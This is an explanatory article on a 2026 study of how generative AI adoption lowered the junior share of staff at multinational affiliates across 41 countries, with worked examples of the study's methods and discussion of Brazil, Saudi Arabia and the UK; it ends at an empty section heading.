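# How the fall in junior employment share at AI-adopting firms varied across countries in the 2026 Chandar and Klein Teeselink study

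## What the study asked and what it found on average

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand* (2026) is a working paper on how a firm's workforce changes after the firm adopts generative AI, which produces content such as text, code and images. The economists Bharat Chandar, of Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, and Bouke Klein Teeselink, of King's College London, released it on 21 September 2026. Using data from 41 countries, they found that junior employees' share of staff fell at adopting firms, mostly because senior employment grew.

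Some of the best-known evidence on AI and entry-level work covers only the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), for example, tracks millions of American workers through payroll records. In October 2025, Chandar wrote in *AI and Labor Markets* that economists did not yet know how employment was changing in other countries and lacked data on which firms actually use AI. He and Klein Teeselink studied both in their 41-country paper.

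### Why the answer is not obvious

Chandar and Klein Teeselink ask which workers gain and which lose when a firm adopts generative AI. The question is hard because a tool that saves labour does not have to reduce employment. In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink imagined a freelance researcher who sells ten pieces of research a year at $10,000 each. AI then halves the time each piece takes, and competition halves the price. If customers still want ten pieces, the researcher has half as much work; if they want twenty, the same amount; and if they want more than twenty, there is more work for researchers than before. The effect on employment therefore depends on how strongly demand responds to the lower price, and Klein Teeselink said economists know little about that for most jobs.

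The other complication is that AI may take over one person's tasks and make another person's more valuable. Klein Teeselink gave himself as an example. He no longer writes code and only checks what the AI has written, so he may no longer need a research assistant to write it. In many workplaces, junior staff do the writing and senior staff check it.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink built a model that separates these two forces. One is a firm-wide productivity effect, which is the effect of the firm's higher productivity on its demand for workers generally. The other is a change in task content, which lowers demand for workers who lose tasks to the software and raises it for those whose work expands around it. In a hypothetical case where the productivity effect raised demand for all workers by 2% but junior employment still fell by 3%, the change in task content must have cut demand for juniors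 by roughly 5%. A net change in headcount can therefore understate how much junior work the software has absorbed, because the firm's growth offsets part of the decline.

### The data and the terms

The sample contains 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from January 2021 to March 2026. Chandar and Klein Teeselink count a firm as AI-adopting if its job advertisements involve the use of generative AI. Few firms announce in any other systematic way that they have started using AI, and advertisements exist in every country in the sample. However, a firm that adopts AI without mentioning it in an advertisement may be counted as a non-adopter. The data begin almost two years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they include a period when hardly any firm had adopted generative AI.

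"Junior" and "senior" appear to refer to job level rather than age. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), a Bloomberg report by Saijel Kishan, uses the terms "senior positions" and "lower-level workers". Neither that report nor the paper's abstract gives the exact line between the two groups. The distinction between job level and age matters for comparisons with other work, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in their American study, define young workers as those aged 22 to 25. A 45-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job in a new profession is junior by job level but would not count as young in that study.

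The junior share is the percentage of all staff who are junior employees. Changes in it are measured in percentage points, so a fall from 40% to 38% is a fall of two percentage points, although it is 5% of the starting share.

AI exposure is the extent to which AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it. Klein Teeselink told Singh that in research on the UK he measured it as the fraction of an occupation's tasks that AI could do in half the time a person now needs. A firm's exposure is the average across its employees' occupations. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* puts roofers near the bottom of the range and payroll clerks near the top.

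Chandar and Klein Teeselink use adoption, rather than exposure, to decide which firms to study. A firm can be highly exposed to AI without adopting it, as with a payroll bureau that has never bought an AI product. A roofing company that drafts its quotations with a chatbot has adopted AI, although most of its work is barely exposed. They then use exposure when they look at the occupations in which staffing changed.

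### The average estimates

Business Standard reports the main figures, and the abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* indicates how confident Chandar and Klein Teeselink are in most of the results.

| Outcome at AI-adopting firms | Average estimate | How the abstract puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of staff | down 1.9 percentage points | a reduction, with no qualifier |
| Senior employment | up 6.7% | the main source of the falling share |
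| Junior employment | down 3% | not the main source |
| Total employment | modest growth | "suggestive evidence" |
| Productivity | modest gains | "suggestive evidence" |
| Computer and mathematical roles | up 0.8 percentage points | no mention |

The abstract gives no margins of error, so readers have to judge the certainty of each finding from its wording. Chandar and Klein Teeselink state firmly that the junior share fell and that senior growth was the main cause. They are more cautious about total employment and about juniors in exposed occupations. They write that senior employment shifts towards those occupations, but that their "point estimates suggest" a shift away from them among juniors. A point estimate is the single most likely value, and economists tend to use the phrase when the range around that value is wide. The 3% fall in junior employment calls for similar caution, because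 the abstract gives it less prominence and the wording does not show whether the data rule out no change.

Business Standard quotes another line from the paper, in which Chandar and Klein Teeselink write that AI in exposed occupations is "labor saving" for juniors but raises the demand for senior staff. This is compatible with the 3% figure, though the two seem slightly at odds. The 3% is an average over all junior staff, while the quotation concerns exposed occupations, where one would expect the effect on juniors to be strongest.

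The figure for computer and mathematical roles is in percentage points, so it presumably describes their share of the workforce, not growth in their number. The balance within these roles also shifted towards senior workers. AI-adopting firms therefore had a larger share of their workforce in one of the most exposed groups of occupations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure simply means job loss.

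### Change over five years, or a gap from other firms?

According to the abstract, foreign affiliates of AI-adopting companies reduce the junior share "relative to comparable control affiliates", meaning similar operations of companies that have not adopted AI. Business Standard reports that senior employment rose by 6.7% "over five years at companies adopting AI" and that junior employment fell by 3% in the same period. Read literally, those figures are changes in staff numbers at adopting firms between 2021 and 2026, not differences from other firms.

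The abstract's version is almost certainly the right one for all three headline figures. The abstract describes an event study, which follows two groups before and after an event and measures how far they diverge, so its results are gaps between groups rather than simple changes over time. The dates also support the abstract's version. Five years is roughly the length of the data window, and hardly any firm could have used generative AI for five years by March 2026, when ChatGPT was less than three and a half years old. Even Business Standard's opening sentence compares companies that use AI with companies that do not.

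"Down 3%" compares junior employment at the adopters with where it would probably have stood without adoption, so the number of junior employees could still have risen or fallen over time. If junior employment at the control affiliates grew by 5% over some period, a 3% shortfall against them would leave junior employment at the adopters about 1.9% higher than at the start. If it shrank by 5% at the controls, the same shortfall would mean a drop of nearly 8% at the adopters.

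A raw five-year change would also include changes that AI did not cause. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied the adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms. Early adopters were already hiring more workers before Copilot launched, and their workforces were larger, more technical and older. Firms like these might well have added senior staff over five years without AI. Comparison with similar affiliates is meant to remove that growth, and how well it does so depends on the choice of controls and the use of foreign affiliates.

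Business Standard reports that "overall hiring increased", but the abstract describes modest growth in overall employment, which is a different quantity. Raymond and Dillon found that at firms that adopted Copilot because of a scheduled software review, it cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% but had no effect on the number of technical staff over the year they measured. The 6.7% and 3% figures concern the number of people employed, not changes in hiring.

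### What the numbers do to a firm of 100 people

A hypothetical firm with 30 juniors and 70 seniors has a junior share of 30%. If its staffing changed in line with the two average estimates, a 3% reduction in juniors would leave 29.1, and 6.7% growth in seniors would bring them to 74.7. Juniors would then be 29.1 of 103.8 staff, or about 28.0%, a fall of about two percentage points.

Senior growth alone would leave the firm with 30 juniors among 104.7 people, lowering the junior share by about 1.3 points. Junior losses alone would leave it with 29.1 juniors among 99.1 people, lowering the share by about 0.6 points. Roughly two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from senior growth, in line with the abstract. Per 100 original employees, the firm lost fewer than one junior and gained nearly five seniors, though someone who saw only the headline about a shrinking junior share could easily assume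 the reverse.

Promotion can produce the same pattern. If the firm promotes two of its 30 juniors and does not replace them, it has 28 juniors and 72 seniors, and the junior share falls by two points although nobody has left or joined. Promotion could account for some of the average result but not all of it, because it adds only one senior for each junior lost, while the firm in the earlier example gained about five.

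For any starting share $s$, with junior employment changing by a proportion $j$ and senior employment by $k$, the new share is

$$s' = \frac{s(1+j)}{s(1+j) + (1-s)(1+k)}$$

With $j = -0.03$ and $k = 0.067$, different invented firms come out like this:

| Junior share before | Junior share after | Fall in points | Change in total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2% | 0.8 | +5.7% |
| 30% | 28.0% | 2.0 | +3.8% |
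| 50% | 47.6% | 2.4 | +1.9% |
| 70% | 68.0% | 2.0 | −0.1% |

The three reported averages are most consistent with a starting junior share a little under 30%, but the sample's actual share may be different. Researchers estimate such effects separately, so the results need not add up exactly. For instance, an affiliate with no juniors has a junior share of zero but no defined percentage change in junior employment, so it can be included in one calculation and not the other. The average of many firms' junior shares also differs from the junior share of all those firms combined.

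The table matters more for comparisons between countries. In every row, the firm responds to AI with 3% fewer juniors and 6.7% more seniors, but the fall in the junior share ranges from less than one percentage point to well over two. Even where AI has had the same proportional effect on each group of workers, the junior share can fall by different amounts in two countries if their affiliates started with different shares of juniors.

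## How the study estimated the effect of adoption across borders

Chandar and Klein Teeselink used job advertisements to identify companies that had adopted generative AI. To separate the technology's effect on staffing from changes those companies would have made anyway, they compared the adopters' foreign operations with similar operations elsewhere.

### Reading adoption from job advertisements

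A job advertisement describes the work a company wants done, and often the tools the new employee will use. If a company in Warsaw advertises for a marketing analyst to draft campaign text with ChatGPT and check it before publication, that advertisement would count because the job involves using generative AI. So would an advertisement for an engineer to connect a language model to the company's customer records. But a company might mention ChatGPT only to tell applicants not to write their cover letters with it. A simple word search would wrongly count that advertisement, even though it reveals nothing about how the company works. The abstract refers only to advertisements that "involve generative AI use" and does not give Chandar and Klein Teeselink's exact rule.

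Economists have used this kind of evidence before. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues measured AI adoption from 180 million job vacancies and the job histories of 535 million people. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in an American study with a similar design, look for "GenAI integrator" postings, which show that a firm is putting generative AI to use. This test is fairly demanding, because a company that hires someone to install AI is probably more committed to the technology than one that wants its marketing analyst to know ChatGPT.

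Job advertisements probably miss a lot of adoption, because some companies buy AI licences for their existing staff, some small businesses recruit by word of mouth, and some employees use a chatbot without telling anyone. *New International Survey Finds 70% of Firms Using AI* (Werner, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and other advanced economies. Probably far fewer than 70% of firms mention generative AI when they recruit, so some of the affiliates in the comparison group must be using it too. A simple comparison would therefore understate the effect. If AI lowered the junior share by four percentage points, and half of the comparison group also used it, the measured gap would be only two points.

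Firms that recruit a lot are also easier to identify as AI adopters. If one in every 200 advertisements from AI-using firms mentioned AI, a firm that posted ten advertisements would have about a 5% chance of being counted as an adopter, while a firm that posted 500 would have about a 92% chance. A firm that adopted AI and stopped recruiting would be counted as a non-adopter. This is a problem for a study of employment because the measure is most likely to miss the firms where AI has replaced hiring.

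Firms also don't always fill the jobs they advertise. Hellsten, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs*, found that Swedish firms awarded AI subsidies posted more vacancies for five years, with no detectable change in employment. Chandar and Klein Teeselink avoid part of this problem because they count staff in employment records and use advertisements only to identify adopters. But they could still misdate adoption, or count a company as an adopter when its AI plans came to nothing.

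Researchers working in one country can sometimes measure adoption better. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses an official Danish survey that asks firms about AI directly. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) tracks what American firms spend on AI. Spending data also show how much a firm uses AI, which a yes-or-no measure does not. Kharazian and colleagues found that employment grew roughly 10% at the heaviest spenders and did not change significantly at the lightest.

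### Why a direct comparison would mislead

Suppose a software company wins a large contract, so it hires experienced engineers and buys an AI coding assistant to meet the deadline. Its junior share then falls, but the contract caused both the fall and the adoption of AI. A researcher who compared this company with one that had won no contract would wrongly attribute the fall to AI.

Adopters differ from other firms in ways that make this likely. Bonin and colleagues found that Danish adopters were larger and employed more people in AI-exposed occupations. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found that adopters in Europe were more innovative and paid higher wages. A researcher can compare firms of the same size in the same industry, but other differences, such as the quality of management, are harder to see. *Mind the Gap*, which compares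 surveys from Europe and the United States, links adoption closely to how firms manage their personnel. A well-run company may both adopt AI early and be good at attracting senior staff, and its job advertisements may not show how well run it is.

Bonin and colleagues compare each firm with the employment path it was already on, then check whether adopters fall further behind their paths than non-adopters do. Chandar and Klein Teeselink use an event study, which also relies on what happened before adoption.

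### How the event study works

An event study lines companies up by the date they adopted AI instead of by calendar date. The researcher then measures the gap between adopters and the comparison group in each period before and after adoption. The figures below are invented.

| Time relative to adoption | Junior share, affiliates of adopters | Junior share, control affiliates | Gap in points | Change in gap since the year before adoption |
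|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 32.0% | 30.0% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| One year before | 31.5% | 29.5% | 2.0 | baseline |
| One year after | 30.0% | 29.0% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Two years after | 28.6% | 28.5% | 0.1 | −1.9 |

The junior share falls by 2.9 percentage points from the baseline at the adopters' affiliates and by one point at the control affiliates, so the estimated effect is a drop of 1.9 points. The adopters start with a higher junior share than the controls, but this doesn't bias the estimate as long as the gap would have stayed constant without AI.

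In textbook form, the same calculation is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} \beta_k D_{it}^{k} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the junior share at affiliate $i$ in period $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ captures permanent differences between affiliates, and $\gamma_t$ captures changes common to all affiliates in a period. $D_{it}^{k}$ equals one when an adopter's affiliate is $k$ periods from adoption, and zero otherwise. The $\beta_k$ are the estimates of interest and correspond to the last column of the table, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's own equation presumably has more terms, since theirs is an "instrumented" event study.

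Comparing the groups before adoption tests whether they were already drifting apart. In the invented table, the gap is the same in both periods before adoption, so nothing suggests that they were. If the gap had shrunk from 3.5 points two years before adoption to 2.0 one year before, the later decline would look like a continuation of that trend. Klein Teeselink applied this test in his British study, where he compared firms with high and low exposure to AI. He told Singh that the two groups behaved very similarly until the release of ChatGPT and then gradually diverged.

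Passing the test does not rule out another cause that arrives at the same time as AI. The software company's contract, for example, could leave the earlier periods flat. The test also depends on getting the adoption date right. If a company used AI for a year before the first advertisement that revealed it, some of the effect would show up in the "before" periods, and the test could fail even though the effect was real.

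The data end in March 2026, so the study follows a company that adopted AI in early 2023 for about three years after adoption, and one that adopted in late 2025 for a few months. If companies in one country generally adopted later, that country's average covers less time for staffing to change.

### Why the authors look at foreign affiliates

An instrument is a source of variation in adoption that should affect employment only through adoption. Raymond and Dillon, for example, used the timetable on which companies review their software purchases. A company whose review falls soon after the launch of GitHub Copilot is more likely to adopt it early, and the company chose its review date for other reasons. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues based an instrument on the universities where firms had previously recruited.

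Chandar and Klein Teeselink do not name their instrument in the abstract, but they describe their result as one about "foreign affiliates of AI-adopting companies". This suggests that they use adoption elsewhere in the company, probably at its headquarters or in its home country, to predict adoption abroad. For example, if a German manufacturer's head office buys an AI system for the whole group, its Brazilian subsidiary gets the system too, whether or not business in Brazil is going well.

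Counting staff in a different country from the advertisement also helps with a problem in using job advertisements to identify adopters. If a company advertises for a senior AI engineer and then hires one, the advertisement marks the company as an adopter and the hire adds to its senior staff, so adoption and senior growth go together almost by definition. If the advertisement appears in Germany and the researcher counts staff in Brazil, the count doesn't include the engineer hired in Germany.

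In its simplest form, an instrument gives an estimate by division:

$$\text{effect of adoption} = \frac{\text{difference in junior share due to the instrument}}{\text{difference in adoption due to the instrument}}$$

In a hypothetical example, 60% of affiliates with adopting parents use AI, compared with 20% of control affiliates, and the junior share falls by 0.8 percentage points more in the first group. The parents' decisions changed AI use at 40 of every 100 affiliates, so the effect at those affiliates is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or two percentage points. This estimate applies to affiliates that use AI because their parent does, not to those that would have adopted it on their own.

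When advertisements miss some adopters, a simple comparison understates the effect, but dividing by the difference in adoption overstates it. If advertisements reveal only half of the AI use in each group, the difference in adoption appears to be 20 points instead of 40, and the estimated effect doubles to four points. It isn't clear from the abstract or from Business Standard whether the reported fall of 1.9 points was scaled this way. Scaling could greatly distort comparisons between countries, because a country where companies rarely mention AI in advertisements might appear to have an unusually strong effect.

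### Could something other than AI have crossed the border?

The estimate is causal only if the parent company's adoption of AI is unrelated to other changes that reach its affiliates. This is a strong assumption, because head offices send their affiliates budgets, restructuring plans and hiring rules as well as software.

If a company stopped recruiting in every country to save money in the same year it bought AI, the effect of the freeze could be mistaken for an effect of AI. But a general freeze would hold back senior employment too, and the study's average result comes mainly from senior growth. A freeze on graduate recruitment alone would fit the 3% fall in junior employment better, but it would not explain why the affiliates gained seniors.

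An expansion is harder to dismiss. A parent may modernise the whole group, with new data systems, a new online business and experienced people to run them in each country. Generative AI would be one part of the programme and would appear in the company's advertisements. The affiliates would gain senior staff even if the AI tools were useless. Aldasoro and colleagues stress that firms need to invest in software, data and training to get the full benefit of AI, so adoption and wider modernisation probably often happen together. A change in the parent's remote work policy could reach affiliates in the same way.

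A company's use of AI could also affect an affiliate that never uses it. Many multinationals have service centres abroad that process invoices or answer customers for the whole group. If head office automates its invoices, the centre may need fewer junior clerks even though nobody there uses AI. It would be a mistake to attribute those job losses to adoption at the affiliate, because they would result from adoption elsewhere in the company.

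Comparing affiliates within the same country and industry would rule out some other explanations. A recession in Brazil or a higher Brazilian minimum wage, for example, should affect the subsidiaries of adopters and non-adopters alike. Chandar and Klein Teeselink call their control affiliates "comparable", which probably means they were matched in a similar way, though they do not define the word in the abstract. Matching by country would not rule out the effect of a decision made at one parent's headquarters.

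One way to test whether AI caused the fall is to look at affiliates in countries where the main AI products were unavailable. If their junior share fell just as much when the parent adopted AI, some other change across the company must have been responsible. A second test is to look at occupations with little exposure to AI, since a general reorganisation should affect them too. The study has some evidence on this, because it found that staffing changed differently in exposed occupations.

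On balance, this design is much better than comparing adopters with everyone else, but its assumption is less plausible than the one Raymond and Dillon need. They use the date of a software review, and it is hard to see how that administrative detail would affect hiring except through the software. A parent company's decision to adopt AI is made by the same people who decide how many managers to employ in São Paulo, so it could be connected to hiring in other ways. Raymond and Dillon's cleaner instrument, however, answers a narrower question, about a single coding product.

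### Splitting the change in demand

The model in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* divides the change in demand for each type of worker into the two parts introduced earlier: a productivity effect common to the whole firm and a change in the tasks of that type of worker. Hampole and colleagues also separate the tasks that AI takes over from the gains to the firm as a whole. A simplified version, which leaves out much of what an economic model would contain, is

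$$\Delta L_g = P + T_g$$

where $\Delta L_g$ is the percentage change in employment of group $g$, $P$ is the productivity effect, and $T_g$ is the effect of the change in that group's tasks.

$P$ depends on both the productivity gain and how strongly sales respond to lower prices. If the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, $P$ is roughly $(\varepsilon - 1)a$ for small changes, where $a$ is the productivity gain and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If $a$ is 5%, demand for workers rises by about 2% when $\varepsilon$ is 1.4 and falls by about 2% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.6.

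Putting the average estimates into the simplified equation shows how much depends on $P$. The values of $P$ below are assumptions.

| Assumed productivity effect | Implied task effect for juniors | Implied task effect for seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.0% | +6.7% |
| 2% | −5.0% | +4.7% |
| 5% | −8.0% | +1.7% |

The difference between the two task effects is 9.7 percentage points in every row, because $P$ is the same for both groups and cancels out. If the estimates are causal, changes in employment therefore show that AI favoured seniors over juniors. To work out how much work AI took from juniors, the researcher also needs other information, such as the change in employment among people whose tasks AI barely affects.

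Chandar and Klein Teeselink report only "suggestive evidence of modest productivity gains" from the split. If the productivity effect on employment was also modest, most of the growth in senior employment must have come from a change in what senior workers do. The productivity effect would have to be 6.7% to explain all of that growth.

The results by occupation fit that reading. Senior employment shifted towards occupations more exposed to AI. For example, an affiliate might go from 100 seniors, 40 of them in exposed occupations, to 107 seniors, 46 of them in exposed occupations. Junior employment appears to have shifted away from exposed occupations, but this result is less certain. The same occupation can gain seniors while losing juniors, since it can include both a senior engineer who reviews code and a junior who writes it.

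A modernisation programme could also produce part of this pattern, because it would mostly need experienced software and data staff, whose occupations are highly exposed to AI. The fall among juniors in those occupations would be better evidence of an effect from AI, but it is the less certain of the two results.

The task effect also picks up changes that have little to do with tasks. Klein Teeselink told Singh that the decline in his British study might reflect firms recruiting less because they do not know whether they will need people in a few years. If that hesitation affected only juniors, it would look like lost tasks in the simplified equation, even if AI had not yet taken over any of their work.

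Transfers within a company raise a similar problem. If a parent company moves ten managers from Munich to São Paulo, senior employment rises at its Brazilian affiliate but not in the group as a whole. King's College London's announcement of the findings, *AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally*, attributes the growth to people "being recruited to senior roles". "Recruited" suggests outside hiring, but the press office may not have had this distinction in mind.

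### Whose jobs a country estimate covers

With this design, a result for Brazil covers only the Brazilian operations of foreign companies, which excludes Brazilian companies at home, the public sector and the many people who are self-employed. The same limit applies to rich countries. An estimate for the United States would include a German carmaker's plant in South Carolina but not Google's offices in California.

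Multinationals may respond to AI differently from smaller companies. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that the whole employment shortfall at adopters came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. A sample of multinationals would contain few such firms, so its estimate for Denmark could be accurate for the firms it covers and still miss most of AI's effect on employment there.

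The 154 million employment records in Chandar and Klein Teeselink's study most likely come from online career profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, though the abstract does not identify the source. Payroll and tax registers are national, and few governments would let researchers combine them across 41 countries, whereas profiles list employers, job titles and dates in much the same format everywhere. Hosseini and Lichtinger used American résumé data covering 65 million workers for a similar purpose.

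If the records do come from profiles, they cover some workers much better than others. An accountant has much more reason to keep a profile up to date than a warehouse worker or a cleaner, and someone paid in cash without a contract may not appear in any formal employment record. Informal work is common in many poorer countries, so the data there would represent a smaller and better-paid part of the workforce. This is less serious for the estimate itself because the study is restricted to multinationals, whose affiliates mostly employ people formally. It still matters to anyone applying the result to a whole country.

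Poor coverage can distort the estimate even within an affiliate. If a call centre had 80 juniors and 20 seniors, but only 20% of the juniors and 80% of the seniors had profiles, the data would show 16 of each, a junior share of 50% instead of 80%. If junior employment then fell by 3% and senior employment rose by 6.7%, the true junior share would fall by about 1.6 percentage points, but the data would show a fall of 2.4 points. Similar coverage gaps at the control affiliates would not remove this error, because it comes from the starting share.

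Job titles also add some noise, because "assistant manager" can mean a supervisor at one company and a new graduate at another, and usage differs between countries. A consistent error would affect adopters and controls in the same country equally, but it would make the level of the junior share hard to compare between countries.

The full sample is very large, but it averages fewer than four million employment records per country, and large economies almost certainly supply far more than that. Precision also depends on the number of companies, because a single head-office decision can affect thousands of employees at one affiliate. Other things being equal, a country with 100 affiliates in the sample would have a margin of error ten times as wide as a country with 10,000.

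## Which countries showed a falling junior share

Junior employees became a smaller share of staff at AI-adopting companies' affiliates in Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. Business Standard gives those three as examples and reports that the shift "occurred in numerous countries", but it does not name the others. The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* names no countries. Neither source gives an estimate or a confidence interval for any single country, so they do not show how far the share fell in the three named countries or what happened in the other 38.

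"Numerous" could mean 15 countries or 40. If the junior share had clearly fallen in all 41, a reporter would probably have said so, so there may well be exceptions. It is also unclear whether any estimate below zero counted as a shift, or only one too far below zero to attribute to chance.

The average effect doesn't show which countries had a falling junior share. If three countries had 60% of the affiliates in the sample, and the junior share fell by 3 percentage points there but by only a quarter of a point in the other 38, the average would be a fall of 1.9 points. The average fall could also be 1.9 points if the share had risen in a dozen countries with few affiliates.

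Of the three named countries, Brazil is an upper-middle-income economy, while Saudi Arabia and the UK are high-income economies with very different labour markets. Business Standard quotes Chandar and Klein Teeselink's finding that junior job losses "run somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies". This tendency across 41 countries is a poor guide to the difference between any two of them, so it does not establish that losses were smaller in Brazil than in the UK.

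"In Brazil" almost certainly refers to affiliates operating in Brazil, whatever the nationality of the parent. The abstract describes results for foreign affiliates, and Business Standard reports a shift within the countries it names. Reading "in Brazil" as Brazilian companies' operations abroad would also fit Saudi Arabia poorly, since many foreign multinationals operate there but few Saudi companies have large workforces in other countries.

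Growth in senior staff alone could explain the falling junior share in any one of the three countries, so the fall does not show that juniors there lost their jobs.

### Which national conditions the comparison removes

All three countries had something else going on in their labour markets during the study. Whether it matters depends on whether it affected adopters and non-adopters equally. For country $c$, a simplified version of the comparison is

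$$\text{estimate}_c = \tau_c + (\lambda_A - \lambda_N)\,s_c$$

where $\tau_c$ is the true effect of adoption on the junior share, $s_c$ is the size of some national change, such as a new tax, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_N$ are the sensitivities of adopters' and non-adopters' junior shares to that change. If the two groups are equally sensitive, the second term is zero and the comparison removes the national change completely.

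Suppose a country introduces a tax that makes junior staff more expensive, and the junior share then falls from 30% to 29% at the control affiliates and from 30% to 27% at the adopters' affiliates. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two, a fall of two percentage points. This estimate is correct if the tax lowered the share by one point in both groups. But if the tax lowered it by 1.5 points at the adopters' affiliates because adopters run bigger graduate schemes, AI accounts for only 1.5 points, and the estimate is half a point too large.

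The control affiliates also have to be in the same country, or the whole effect of the tax would count as an effect of AI.

National rules can also change how firms respond to AI. If the law sets a minimum number of trainees, an affiliate already at the minimum can't cut trainees even if the software does their work, so the true effect $\tau_c$ is smaller in that country. The comparison should keep this difference, because the effect there really is smaller.

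### Brazil

Well over a third of Brazilian workers are informal. Most of them work without the signed employment card that gives access to labour rights, or run an unregistered business. Multinationals employ few people informally, so informality limits which workers the Brazilian result covers more than it distorts the result.

A change in informality could still alter the junior share. If more young people moved from informal work into formal jobs, large employers might hire more juniors. But adopters and non-adopters recruit from the same labour market, so comparing them should remove most of this effect.

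A harder problem is the Brazilian practice of hiring professionals as one-person companies instead of employees. It is common in software and suits well-paid people, who often pay less tax that way. A senior developer on such a contract is not on the client's payroll but may well list the client as an employer on an online profile. If the study's employment records come from profiles, as seems likely, an affiliate that took on five senior contractors could appear to have hired five senior employees. Non-adopters use contractors too, so this distorts the estimate only if adopters increased their use of them faster. An affiliate building AI systems might do so, since it needs experienced developers quickly and perhaps only for a year.

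Brazil also has an apprenticeship quota. Medium-sized and large firms must hire apprentices, mostly aged 14 to 24, equal to between 5% and 15% of their jobs that require vocational training. The quota applies whether or not a firm uses AI, so it can't by itself explain a gap between AI adopters and other firms, but it can make the measured gap smaller than it would be in a country without the rule. For example, an affiliate that would otherwise cut its apprentices from 10 to 4 has to stop at the legal minimum.

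High staff turnover in Brazil's formal labour market has the opposite effect. In the American study of GitHub Copilot, Raymond and Dillon found that adoption reduced hiring but did not affect how many people left the firm. If companies elsewhere adjust in the same way, they can shrink a group of workers only as fast as people in it leave. If two affiliates each start with 40 juniors and stop replacing one in every four who leave, the one with 40% annual turnover loses 16 and has four fewer juniors after a year, while the one with 10% turnover loses four and has one fewer. Over a short period, the same policy would therefore look four times as strong in the first affiliate.

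### Saudi Arabia

Foreigners hold most private-sector jobs in Saudi Arabia, and the government uses quotas to move more Saudis into them. Its main programme, Nitaqat, rates companies by the percentage of their staff who are Saudi, and companies with poor ratings have trouble getting work visas for foreigners. The required percentage varies by industry and rises with company size. Separate quotas cover particular professions. Since October 2025, for example, firms with five or more accountants have had to fill at least 40% of those posts with Saudis, and the figure is due to rise to 70%.

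Many of the Saudis entering private companies are young, so the quotas probably raise the junior share across the economy. The estimate for Saudi Arabia could therefore be a fall even if the junior share at adopters' affiliates rose. For example, if the share went from 25% to 27% at the adopters' affiliates and from 25% to 29% at the control affiliates, the estimate would be a fall of two percentage points. Someone who looked only at the adopters would conclude that AI had not harmed juniors.

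The comparison only partly removes the effect of the quotas, because an affiliate must employ more Saudis as it grows. For example, an affiliate might have 100 staff, 30 of them junior, and just meet a requirement that 30% of staff be Saudi. It then adopts AI and wants to hire seven senior managers, all foreign. Without a quota, it would have 30 juniors among 107 staff, or 28%. With the quota, it must also hire three Saudis. If all three take junior posts, it has 33 juniors among 110 staff, and the junior share stays at 30%. In this case the Saudi estimate would understate how strongly AI shifts companies towards senior staff.

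Another Saudi policy could exaggerate the fall. Since January 2024, foreign companies with regional headquarters outside the kingdom have generally been unable to win government contracts. Many multinationals have therefore opened headquarters in Riyadh, where they need executives, lawyers and finance directors more than trainees. These headquarters are also exempt from the nationality quotas for ten years, so they are under less pressure to hire young Saudis.

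Consultancies, banks and technology companies had strong reasons to open regional headquarters because they sell to the Saudi state. They are also likely to adopt generative AI early. If they brought 20 executives to Riyadh in the year they adopted AI, their junior share would fall for a reason unrelated to AI. A control affiliate in the same industry might have made the same move, but not if it had no government contracts to protect. Opening a regional headquarters is the most serious alternative explanation among the local factors in the three countries, because it adds senior staff, and senior growth is also the main source of the average result. A researcher could test it by excluding companies that opened one.

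### The United Kingdom

Employers cut vacancies for British graduates in 2025, partly because of higher employment costs. That April, the government raised employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the annual pay at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000.

The change made junior staff more expensive relative to senior staff. For a 23-year-old graduate on £25,000, the employer's annual bill rose from about £2,190 to £3,000, an increase of 3.2% of salary. For a manager on £80,000, it rose from about £9,780 to £11,250, or 1.8% of salary. The minimum wage also rose, to £12.71 an hour from April 2026 for people aged 21 and over. That is about £24,800 a year for a 37.5-hour week, not far below what some graduate jobs pay.

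These changes give British employers a reason to hire fewer juniors even if they have never used AI. Because the changes apply to adopters and non-adopters alike, a comparison within the UK removes their effect as long as both groups employ similar proportions of low-paid staff. The tax change affects an affiliate with 300 call-centre workers much more than one with 300 engineers, so similar pay at the control affiliates matters a good deal for the UK comparison.

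Comparing adopters with non-adopters may also understate AI's total effect on junior jobs. The uncertainty about future staffing that Klein Teeselink described to Singh can also affect companies that don't use AI. If those companies hire fewer graduates for this reason, the junior share falls in both groups, and the comparison leaves out the shared fall. A British estimate of minus two points would then include only the effect of a company's own adoption.

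Other research also suggests that the UK lost junior jobs. In Klein Teeselink's own study of British firms, those more exposed to AI hired fewer people and employed fewer juniors, mostly in high-wage work. But Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, warn that the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be the most affected by the shift to working from home. Their data cover new hires and job advertisements in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia. Measuring adoption instead of exposure reduces this problem, but the British result could still reflect remote work if adopters also allowed more of it.

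### How to sort countries by result

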